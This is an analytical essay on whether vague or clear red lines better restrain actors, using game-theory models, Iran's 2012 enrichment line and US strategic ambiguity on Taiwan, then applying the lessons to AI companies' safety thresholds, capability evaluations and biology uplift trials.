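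The known line holds when the penalty D is above 0.3, the narrow range when it is above 0.4, and the wide range when it is above 0.6. Wide uncertainty is harder to enforce because it shrinks what the challenger can safely keep, and a challenger sure of only 0.4 has less to lose by gambling than one sure of 0.7. So ambiguity helps when the penalty is heavy and hurts when it is light, and a little ambiguity is less risky than a lot. When the penalty is very light, no design works. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022) makes the same point about public threats, which an adversary can ignore.

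The model's results would change if the penalty grew with the size of the trespass, and a challenger that dislikes risk would hold back at lighter penalties than these. The assumption most likely to mislead is that D stays the same whether the line is clear or vague. In practice, a challenger multiplies the threatened penalty by the chance that the defender will impose it. A vague line can weaken the penalty it depends on, because a reluctant defender can say that the challenger hasn't quite crossed. If the challenger thinks that a penalty of 1 has only an even chance of following, it will treat it as a penalty of 0.5 and, under the wide range, go to 1 instead of stopping at 0.4.

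### When the challenger also decides where the line is

In the discussion so far, someone other than the challenger has set the line. Under a voluntary safety framework, the company approaching the line usually decides where it is, and when it does, uncertainty about the line no longer restrains it.

If the company in the model advances first and interprets the wording afterwards, and any reading from 0.4 to 1 is defensible, it can always choose a reading that puts the line at or beyond the point it has reached. It then has no chance of being penalised, however large the penalty, so it goes to 1. A vague line that the company interprets for itself therefore restrains the company no more than the most permissive reading would. The company can't do this with a known line of 0.7, provided that outsiders can see how far it has gone and apply the line themselves.

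The company may be quite unsure in March how its leaders will read the policy in September, but it knows that they will be the ones reading it. Schelling's booby traps likewise don't deter the person who laid them and kept the map. Schelling also wrote that deterrence usually fails because somebody saw an option that the threatening government had failed to remove. A framework that reserves the final judgement to the company deliberately leaves it such an option.

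Ambiguity can therefore restrain a company only if someone else at least sometimes decides whether it has crossed the line. Suppose an outsider sometimes judges this by its own reading, with a penalty of 1 if it finds that the company has crossed. For the wide range to hold the company at 0.4, the outsider must step in more than 60 per cent of the time. For a known line to hold it at 0.7, 30 per cent is enough. A clear line works better when the reviewer is weak or only steps in occasionally, as is the case for most companies.

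One objection is that a company isn't a single person. A product team may not know how strictly the officer in charge of the safety policy will interpret it. It is then in much the same position as the ordinary challenger, and may start on safeguards early to avoid a refusal later. This seems right and is probably the best argument for vague wording inside a company. But it depends on the officer being able to refuse superiors as well as the people below. At Anthropic the chief executive shares the final decision, so the person under the most commercial pressure is also one of the two who decide what the policy means.

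Another objection is that uncertainty about the danger itself might restrain a company even when uncertainty about the wording doesn't, because no company can decide how capable a model must be before it helps someone cause a pandemic. In the model, this holds only if the company expects to bear a large share of the loss. Most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people, so for a company that counts only its own losses, D may be small even when the total harm is enormous. Uncertainty does little to restrain a company when D is small. Leaders who care about other people's losses, as many say they do, would behave differently.

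The argument allows for companies that interpret a vague trigger cautiously, as OpenAI did with its early announcement about the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. But that caution was OpenAI's choice, and the same trigger would have let a less cautious company wait.

### Israel's red line of 2012

In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the best-known attempt to set a measurable red line for a continuous activity in a speech to the United Nations about Iran. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, describes how he drew a line on a chart to show the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran must not pass, with an implied threat of military action.

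Enriching uranium raises its proportion of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Iran was producing uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90. Netanyahu's limit was on how much of this material Iran could accumulate. He didn't specify a weight in the speech, but analysts generally took the limit to be about 240 to 250 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

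Netanyahu argued that "red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war". Singh (2012) made a similar case the following month in *Defining Our Red Lines*, adding that Iran had proceeded carefully despite its bluster. A known line should stop a challenger that proceeds carefully.

Iran did stop short of the line. Its stock of 20 per cent uranium, in the gaseous form used for enrichment, was about 90 kilograms shortly before the speech and nearly 170 by February 2013. It then grew more slowly and was just under 200 that November, when Iran accepted an interim agreement to stop producing the material. Iran had kept producing it until then, but stayed under the limit by turning part of its output into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, pointed out that this process was partly reversible and that Iran could make the uranium usable for military purposes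 again within weeks. Guzansky therefore suggested that Iran's restraint might mean it had got round the line, not that the line had worked.

Guzansky warned in July 2013 that Iran could also respect the limit while making progress on plutonium, on missiles to deliver a weapon, or on its capacity to enrich. Iran continued work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. It also increased its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 11,000 around the time of the speech to about 19,000 in November 2013, including roughly 1,000 of a more efficient model. With more centrifuges, it could have turned the same stock into weapons-grade uranium faster, so 240 kilograms gave less warning in 2013 than in 2012. A fixed limit on training compute similarly loses its meaning as algorithms improve.

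This looks like the behaviour the theory predicts near a known but incomplete line, but other possible causes weaken the evidence. Iran had begun turning 20 per cent uranium into reactor fuel, and adding centrifuges, before Netanyahu spoke. Sanctions were hurting its economy, and in June 2013 it elected a president who wanted a deal. The stock grew more slowly as it neared the limit, which suggests that the line had some effect, but nobody can say how much.

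Guzansky lists several red lines Israel had set in the previous decade, including mastery of enrichment technology, the start of enrichment and the opening of an underground plant at Fordow. Iran crossed or got round each of them. Some were clear, since anyone could tell whether enrichment had begun, so clarity alone cannot explain what happened in 2012. Iran may have taken the threat of an attack more seriously by then. It may also have found the 2012 line easy to respect because it had a civilian use for the uranium.

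American officials were vaguer, saying for example that "a nuclear Iran" was a red line. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) argues that presidents could safely be this vague while Iran was many months or years from having material for a bomb. By late 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent and was perhaps a month from having enough. The American envoy was still warning only that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Three years later, *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) urged American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a line. The collapse of the agreement probably did more than the vague wording to speed up Iran's programme, but uncertainty about the line clearly did not keep Iran far from it.

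Guzansky preferred a partly vague line, because exact limits known to both sides encourage the other side to find ways around them. This is close to the narrow range in the model and, as in the model, the other side, here Iran, had to believe in the penalty.

### Where else to draw a nuclear line

Netanyahu could have drawn the line elsewhere. States trying to stop a nuclear programme can object to a stock of material, a type of plant, the building of a weapon, or a test explosion, and each choice has different weaknesses.

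Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, sets out the case for drawing the line at a nuclear test. A test is the hardest step to miss, because the explosion is visible from a distance and states have regularly announced their weapons programmes with one. An earlier line also catches countries such as Japan, which have accumulated material usable in weapons without deciding to build any. Treating such countries as guilty may give them a reason to build weapons. But a state can acquire weapons without testing them, as Israel did, or call its test peaceful, as India did in 1974 to a fairly mild international reaction. A test also comes late in a weapons programme, though Lebovic replies that a country may still face a long period of trial and error before it has a weapon it can deliver.

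Building a weapon is closer to what other states fear, but it is much harder to see. Brewer and Miller estimated that once Iran had the material, it would need another year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could carry, and that inspectors would not be tracking that work. Hymans and Gratias contrast President Obama, who embraced this line ("no Iranian nuclear weapon"), with Netanyahu, who opposed even the capability to make one. They explain that Netanyahu's position implicitly treats enough highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. That makes the line easy to measure where inspectors have access, but it replaces the thing feared with something that usually comes before it.

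Measurable lines also tend to be incomplete. In early 2012 the Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the American administration for singling out enrichment above 90 per cent, because this suggested that the administration would tolerate work on designing or testing a warhead. Lines based on types of plant can also leave gaps. A policy aimed at reactors and plutonium does not cover centrifuge plants, which can be small and therefore easier to hide than a large reactor.

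Lebovic's more basic complaint is that all these measures distract governments from intentions. American hawks and doves argued for decades over counts of Soviet missiles. The argument lost its force once Soviet concessions in arms control had changed the hawks' minds about Soviet goals, although the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had changed little. Lebovic is probably right that intentions matter more than the numbers. But intentions are also hardest for outsiders to observe, and a red line that depended on them would leave almost everything to the judgement of whoever enforced it.

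States often make the forbidden act clear but leave the penalty vague. In September 1962 Kennedy warned that if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, "the gravest issues would arise", without saying what he would do. The warning came too late to stop missiles that were already on their way, but it left him free to choose a blockade over an air strike. Israel and the United States likewise told Iran what it must not do and left their response open. This combination suits a state threatening a rival, because the rival has to worry about the worst response the state might choose. It is a poor fit for a company's promise about its own models, because a company that leaves its response open will later choose that response itself and has no reason to fear choosing one that is too severe.

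## The debate over strategic ambiguity on Taiwan

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving others unsure whether, when or how one will respond. The best-known case is US policy on Taiwan, which aims to restrain both the Chinese and Taiwanese governments. China claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed at the end of 1979, the United States has not formally said whether it would fight to prevent that.

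### What Washington has left unsaid

In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and ended formal relations with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act. Taiwan Insight's *A response to Richard Haass’s article in CFR* (2019) quotes Haass, an American foreign-policy analyst, as saying that under the Act the United States would support Taiwan's self-defence and keep the capacity to come to its aid, but that the Act left vague "whether it actually would".

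Strategic ambiguity predates the Taiwan Relations Act. RSIS (2021), a school of international studies in Singapore, traces it to 1950, when President Truman urged the rival Chinese governments in Beijing and Taipei to stop fighting and put off a decision on Taiwan's status. Ambiguity also carried little risk at first. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* points out that China could not have crossed the strait in 1982 and that Washington wanted Beijing's help against the Soviet Union.

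In *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit*, the political scientist Brett Benson (2022) describes two ways a war could start. China might attack because it thinks Taiwan is moving too close to independence, or to stop Taiwan and the United States from becoming formal allies. The possibility of American intervention discourages an attack. Because intervention isn't guaranteed, Taiwan has reason not to provoke an attack, and China has no alliance to prevent.

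### Why one promise cannot easily restrain both sides

Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of both governments, that the United States would fight. Suppose China gains 4 from an unprovoked attack if the Americans stay out and loses 6 if they fight. Its expected gain is

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p,

so it holds back when p is above 0.4.

Now suppose that China would attack after a declaration of independence whatever it expected the Americans to do. Taiwan gains 3 from declaring independence if the United States then defends it and loses 7 if not. Its expected gain is

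3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7,

so it holds back when p is below 0.7.

| What both governments expect | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out (p = 0) | Attacks | Holds back |
| An even chance (p = 0.5) | Holds back | Holds back |
| The United States will fight (p = 1) | Attacks only if Taiwan declares independence | Declares independence |

War follows if the United States makes clear either that it would defend Taiwan or that it wouldn't, but not if China and Taiwan both estimate the probability that it would, p, at between 0.4 and 0.7. If China's forces improve until its loss from a war with the United States would be only 1, it holds back only when p is above 0.8. Taiwan still holds back only when p is below 0.7, so no shared estimate restrains both.

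Ambiguity might work if each side fears a different outcome. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a game-theory paper, assumes that China and Taiwan can't assign any probability to American intentions. In its model, China then acts as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan acts as if the United States would not, and this deters better than any clear policy. The risk with Taiwan in this model is that it would spend less on its own defence if it could count on American protection.

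The result depends on both governments planning for the worst, but a confident Chinese leader might plan for the best. In the model, a guarantor can also use this kind of ambiguity only if it is sufficiently stronger than its competitor. As China catches up, the United States gives Taiwan a firm commitment to keep it from changing sides, even though this weakens deterrence.

### The case for a clear promise

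In September 2020 Haass and David Sacks, both then at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that ambiguity had "run its course". *‘Strategic Clarity’ on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* (The American Conservative, 2020) quotes their main passage and attacks it. Haass and Sacks thought ambiguity was unlikely to deter a more assertive China with growing military power, and wanted Washington to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They also thought that deterring Taiwan from declaring independence was "no longer a primary concern". In terms of the example above, they believed that the p needed to deter China had risen and that Taiwan's limit no longer mattered much.

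Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* argues that Beijing should treat whatever commitment Washington announces as the most it will do, so a vague promise will look like a weak one. National Institute Press (2022) objects that no other field considers ambiguous signals a useful way to shape behaviour. This is overstated, since tax authorities don't tell people whose returns they will audit. But taxpayers do know the rule and the penalty, whereas strategic ambiguity over Taiwan leaves the penalty in doubt.

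ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity*, which collects arguments from both sides, includes the claim that China's armed forces already expect to fight the Americans and are preparing for it. If so, an explicit American promise to defend Taiwan would only state what everyone already believes. That makes a promise sound safer, but it also removes much of the reason to make one, because China would learn little from it. A better argument in the collection is that ambiguity could fail on Taiwan's side too. If Taiwan's people lost faith in American help, their leaders might move towards independence on their own.

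### The replies

The Diplomat's *‘Strategic Clarity’ Won’t Solve the United States’ Taiwan Dilemma* (2020) replied that an open commitment means little unless the United States is certain to have the capacity to keep it. That doubt has grown. According to Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, the 2025 US National Security Strategy acknowledges that, without help from allies, American forces cannot stay strong enough to deter China along the island chain that includes Taiwan.

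Benson objects that a promise takes effect at once, while the bases, joint exercises and command arrangements that would make it believable take years. China would have a reason to strike before those were in place, much as it attacked islands in the strait in 1954 to try to prevent a defence treaty between Taiwan and the United States. Benson also doubts that Taiwan needs more encouragement. In surveys from 2002 to 2020, between 60 and 75 per cent of Taiwanese respondents already believed that the United States would send troops.

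The best direct evidence on Taiwan's side comes from two survey experiments reported in *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity* (Johnston, Tsai and colleagues, 2021). Random samples of Taiwanese people read different scenarios about a conflict with China. In the 2019 scenarios, China had attacked, but they varied in whether Taiwan had declared independence and whether the United States was neutral, hesitating or fighting. People were more willing to fight when American help was certain, and less willing if Taiwan had declared independence first. In the 2020 survey, about 47 per cent supported independence when American help was certain, compared with about 39 per cent when it was uncertain.

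So certainty had the effect each camp expects. The eight-point rise is meaningful, but it doesn't show that a promise would cause a declaration of independence. The respondents were imagining a Taiwan already under threat or attack from China, and a small rise in support for independence doesn't necessarily lead a government to declare it. Haass and Sacks could accept the finding and still think the risk is small.

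A clear promise can also be conditional. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* proposes two firm but conditional guarantees, one of which is to aid Taiwan after an unprovoked attack. If the other ruled out aid after a declaration of independence, China would face a p close to 1 if it attacked without provocation, and Taiwan would face a p close to 0 if it provoked an attack. Both would hold back, even with the stronger China of the example. Johnston and colleagues also conclude that a clear promise would have to be conditional.

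Promises of this kind are common. Benson's *Constructing International Security* counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members, of which 74 promised help no matter what and 139 only if an outsider started the conflict. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "unprovoked". A declaration of independence is easy to recognise, but a referendum, a new constitution or a presidential visit abroad is not clearly a provocation. Beijing would have strong reasons to call these provocations, and Washington would have to decide whether it agreed, probably in the middle of a crisis.

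### When the policy came under strain

In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. Over the next nine months China held large exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and in March 1996 President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Johnston and colleagues attribute the 1996 exercises partly to Chinese fears that Taiwan was about to pursue independence. China Research Center's *Taiwan Strategic Ambiguity and U.S.-China Engagement* credits ambiguity with largely preventing several crises in the strait from becoming wars between America and China. But ambiguity didn't prevent this crisis from starting. Sending the carriers was also a fairly plain signal, so the outcome is at least as much evidence for showing force as for being ambiguous about its use.

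In 2001 President George W. Bush said the United States would do "whatever it took to help Taiwan defend herself". Many people took this as a promise to fight. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Bringing Clarity to “Ambiguity” on Taiwan* (2020) points out that helping Taiwan to defend itself could also mean sending weapons but not soldiers.

President Biden's statements were less ambiguous. When a reporter asked in May 2022 whether the United States would get involved militarily to defend Taiwan, Biden answered "yes". The White House quickly said that policy had not changed. Biden had said something similar in October 2021, and he later went further, telling CBS News that American troops would fight if China invaded. Officials again said that the policy was the same. RUSI's *US Policy on Taiwan and the Perils of ‘Strategic Ambiguity’* raises the concern that in an actual crisis a president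 might have only a few hours to choose between a war with China and abandoning Taiwan.

These remarks were the closest thing to a test of strategic clarity, and China did not invade, nor did Taiwan declare independence. But the test was a poor one, because each government could choose whether to believe the president or the correction. Repeated corrections may even have created a new kind of ambiguity, where the statement is clear but it is uncertain who speaks for the country.

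### The American position in late 2026

The United States has not officially changed its policy on Taiwan. President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, but as *Fearful Summitry* (deLisle, 2026) notes, the United States did not formally move from "not supporting" Taiwan's independence to "opposing" it, or publicly commit to cutting arms sales. In June the diplomat Michael DeSombre said that Trump supported the Six Assurances, which the Reagan administration gave Taiwan in 1982, but he gave no date for the next arms sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September but did not discuss Taiwan in detail, according to *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). That month the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, repeated that Trump had not changed policy, including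 on the Taiwan Relations Act (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*).

Trump described arms sales to Taiwan as "negotiating chips", according to the research group Beyond the Horizon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) called the result "unstrategic ambiguity". Before the May summit, the Center for American Progress had warned that contradictory signals leave friends afraid of abandonment and may lead adversaries to conclude that they can act with impunity.

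Others are calmer, including Stephen Tan, who judges in Brookings' *A view from Taiwan on Trump’s China visit* that the policy is intact and still seems to restrain both sides. In *A False Sense of U.S.-China Security*, Cooper reports that administration insiders say the same. However, Cooper thinks the Beijing summit made war less likely in the short term but reduced stability later.

The critics have identified a real difference. A threat restrains a government because the government expects to fare worse if it misbehaves than if it behaves well. Under the old policy, China and Taiwan were mainly unsure how the United States would react to their actions. If American help depends on a trade deal instead, neither gains much from restraint over Taiwan, even if the uncertainty is just as great.

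### What decades without a war can show

Defenders of ambiguity often argue that it has kept the peace since 1979. China has not invaded, but for much of that time it could not have. It may also have wanted trade more than territory, or been sure that the Americans would fight. Johnston and colleagues say that without access to internal decisions in Beijing and Taipei, it is hard to determine whether ambiguity deterred either government.

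Even a policy that halved the risk of war would be hard to detect from the historical record. If the yearly chance of war was 1 per cent if ambiguity worked and 2 per cent if it did nothing, the chance of 47 peaceful years would be about 62 per cent and 39 per cent respectively. Those years of peace would be only about 1.6 times as likely if ambiguity worked, which is weak evidence that it did.

It is also hard to compare ambiguity with a clear commitment. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1955 until the end of 1979, and China didn't invade then either, but it was much weaker at the time. The record does rule out the strongest claims on each side, that ambiguity quickly invites an invasion and that a defence commitment quickly causes a war.

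### Ambiguity about weapons

A government can also be vague about what weapons it has, rather than what it will do. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a small state that may be building advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. The small state can refuse inspections, even though they are perfectly accurate and almost free. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small state is probably unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small state's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. Even an armed state may therefore keep quiet, because revealing its weapons could make it look dangerous enough to attack.

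Building weapons costs k and succeeds with probability σ. If an attack comes, having them is worth γ. When nobody can see whether the state is armed, weapons cannot change the chance of an attack, q, so building them pays only if

σγq > k, or q > k/(σγ).

With inspections, weapons bring a second benefit, because opportunists who see them stay away. The state therefore has more reason to build.

Suppose a big power has a 10 per cent chance of being a hawk, a 50 per cent chance of being an opportunist and a 40 per cent chance of being a dove. An attack would do 100 units of damage to the small state, and weapons would prevent 50 of them. A weapons programme costs 10 and succeeds half the time. With inspections, success cuts the chance of attack from 60 to 10 per cent, so the programme's expected benefit is 0.5 × (60 − 5) = 27.5, well above its cost. Without inspections, the programme is worthwhile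 only if the chance of attack exceeds 40 per cent. The small state can then build only some of the time, just often enough that opportunists remain unsure whether it is armed.

Secrecy reduces arming only when the cost of weapons is in a middle range. The state builds very cheap weapons anyway, and it wouldn't build very expensive ones even under inspection. Less arming also doesn't always mean fewer attacks, because an opportunist who cannot see the weapons sometimes attacks an armed state by mistake. In this example the chance of attack is 35 per cent with inspections and can be 40 per cent without them, though other numbers reverse the order. Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein. Before the United States invaded in 2003, he refused to remove all doubt about weapons that Iraq no longer had, because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies.

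### What carries over to a company's promise

American ambiguity can deter China only if the United States could punish an invasion severely. A company that promises to pause can always stop training a model, so the doubt is about whether it will. But a company may also promise to have strong safeguards ready at some level of danger without knowing how to build them. The Diplomat's objection then applies, because clearer wording won't give the company that ability.

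An invasion would also be a single, unmistakable event, and Washington has been able to stay vague partly because China has never forced it to show whether it would defend Taiwan. A company has to apply its policy to every new model. After a few releases, its staff and rivals can see how it interprets that policy, which removes much of the uncertainty the vague wording created.

Rivals are the most plausible second audience. If a company announces that it will stop at a fixed level whatever anyone else does, competitors can prepare for the pause by timing their releases and courting its customers. A vaguer promise gives them less to plan around, which is a reason to keep some ambiguity. This argument is weaker than the one about Taiwan, though. Taipei could provoke the war in which it wanted American help, whereas a rival cannot push another company's model over a threshold, except indirectly,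 by pressuring that company to hurry. Most of a rival's gain would also come from the pause itself, however the promise was worded. And a rival that would like to slow down may find it easier if it knows that its competitor will stop.

Governments may be the closer parallel to Taiwan. A protected ally may spend less on its own defence, and legislators who trust companies to stop voluntarily likewise have less reason to pay for inspectors. A vague promise might keep legislators alert, but only if they noticed it was vague.

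A company worried about its rivals could instead make its promise conditional on their actions, as some competitor clauses already do. This would be clearer than a vague threshold, as long as someone other than the company could tell whether the condition had been met.

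## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

A conditional promise restrains a company only if someone can tell when the condition holds. This is difficult for dangerous capabilities because developers have to test substitutes and then judge how closely those match the capabilities themselves.

### How developers test a model

The easiest tests to run are proxies, which are questions or computer tasks that draw on the same knowledge as the dangerous activity. Human experts average 22 per cent on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions with images. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 48 per cent, according to the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026). When models scored below experts, that was a good reason to think they were safe, but a high score is harder to interpret because someone who can answer questions about a virus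 may still be unable to grow one.

Developers also hire specialists to probe a model in long conversations, a form of red-teaming. Over three days, biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte tried to get help with known biological weapons from Claude Opus 4, including from a version that did not refuse. They judged that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding. Experts can catch mistakes that a quiz would miss, though another team might judge the same conversations differently.

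Trials with human participants come closest to testing what most thresholds describe, because they measure how much a model helps people. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and another had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger protection was 2.8 times, or an average of 70 per cent.

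Anthropic gave the 63 per cent a margin of plus or minus 13 points, a range of 50 to 76 per cent. The score was below the line, but the top of the range was above it, so the trial couldn't show that the model was below the line. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, plus or minus 11 points, and even the top of its range was below the line.

### Allowing for error

Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if its true score on some test is 50 or more. The measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about 95 per cent of measurements fall within 10 points of the true score. If the company acts only when a model measures 50 or more, it misses half the models whose true score is exactly 50. If it acts when a model measures 40 or more, it misses only about 2 per cent of them, but it also acts on half the models whose true score is 40.

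| Measured score at which the company acts | Chance of missing a model truly at 50 | Chance of acting on a model truly at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2% |
| 45 | 16% | 16% |
| 40 | 2% | 50% |

Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake, while moving the line reduces one and increases the other. If the company averages four independent measurements, the standard deviation falls to 2.5. If it then acts on scores of 45 or more, it misses about 2 per cent of models at the limit and wrongly flags only about 2 per cent of models at 40.

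Averaging repeated measurements doesn't help if the test is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose testers fail to draw out the models' full abilities, so that every model scores 5 points too low. A model at the limit of 50 then averages 45. A company that takes one measurement and acts at 40 misses 16 per cent of such models, but a company that takes four and acts at 45 misses half of them. A company that narrows its margin because its results have become more consistent can therefore end up less safe. Anthropic's review of its first year found tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

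The grey zone is the range in which a company can't tell from the evidence whether a model is above or below a threshold. If the company in the example wants two standard deviations of confidence either way, a single score between 40 and 60 will leave it unsure. If each new model scores 5 points higher than the last, about four releases in a row will fall in that range.

### The activation of May 2025

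In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which fell in the grey zone, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It could still rule out that need for Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the line of 2.8, so a company that waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold could have done nothing. Anthropic required evidence that the model was safe, and it didn't have enough.

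It has since applied the same protections to every model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4. It compares models using automated tests and keeps the expensive human trials for weaker models, which might not need the protections. Determining whether a model is at least as capable as Opus 4 is much easier than determining whether it can significantly help someone make a weapon, and outsiders who can use both models can largely make the comparison themselves.

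In February 2026 Anthropic was still unsure whether its ASL-3 models had crossed its threshold for known weapons, writing that they "potentially do meet" it. It didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a job.

### The wet-lab trial

A wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, can directly address the dispute about tacit knowledge. Anthropic supported an extensive trial and found the results ambiguous. It didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund that trial.

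The organisers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Nobody gave them instructions, and the scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

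| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was whether participants succeeded at all three core tasks. Five did so without AI and four with it. The organisers wrote that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

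A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to substantial help.

The laboratory results look much less alarming than the written ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The difference is probably because so much laboratory work depends on manual skill. Participants in the wet-lab trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But 40 per cent of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

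The trial also came too late to guide any release. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), says four new frontier models came out while it was running. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. For some months, it would then be uncertain whether each new model had crossed the threshold. That is tolerable only if the company can still tighten the safeguards later, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

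Even an inconclusive trial can narrow a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. But they thought a fivefold gain in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so a company that measured uplift perfectly would still have to estimate how much danger that uplift added.

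### Ruling out automated research

Anthropic had a different measurement problem with its threshold for automated research. In early 2026, a model crossed that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out that it could. On one internal set of research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic would have considered a model below that cutoff clearly less able than such a researcher, based on the judgement of the person who designed the tests.

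Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether better tools could, within three months, make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought this more likely than not. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never answered the question directly.

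The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic would have had a poor reason for reassurance. Staff also read in the survey's introduction that their answers were a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, which may have put pressure on them.

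METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of science, even though people had been using it for months. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available to a company deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards although it had scored below a cutoff, and judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold although it had scored above one. These decisions are compatible, because failing to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't prove that it has. But in both cases Anthropic relied more on its judgement than on the score. Because it had admitted that this judgement was subjective for Opus 4.6, it produced a sabotage report on the model in February 2026, similar to the analysis it would have had to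 produce if it had declared the threshold crossed.

### A doubling that is hard to apply

Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy and described a new threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found that this seemingly precise phrase could refer either to AI capabilities improving twice as fast or to researchers becoming twice as productive. Anthropic had to explain it within weeks, and version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, specified the first meaning.

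Researchers' productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from additional computing power. If researchers become twice as productive and computing power grows as before, progress speeds up by only 50 per cent. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median estimate of how much the model raised productivity was 100 per cent, a doubling. Under the second reading, critics could have argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold at the time of publication. The wording allowed that argument, though it would have been weak because people often misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work.

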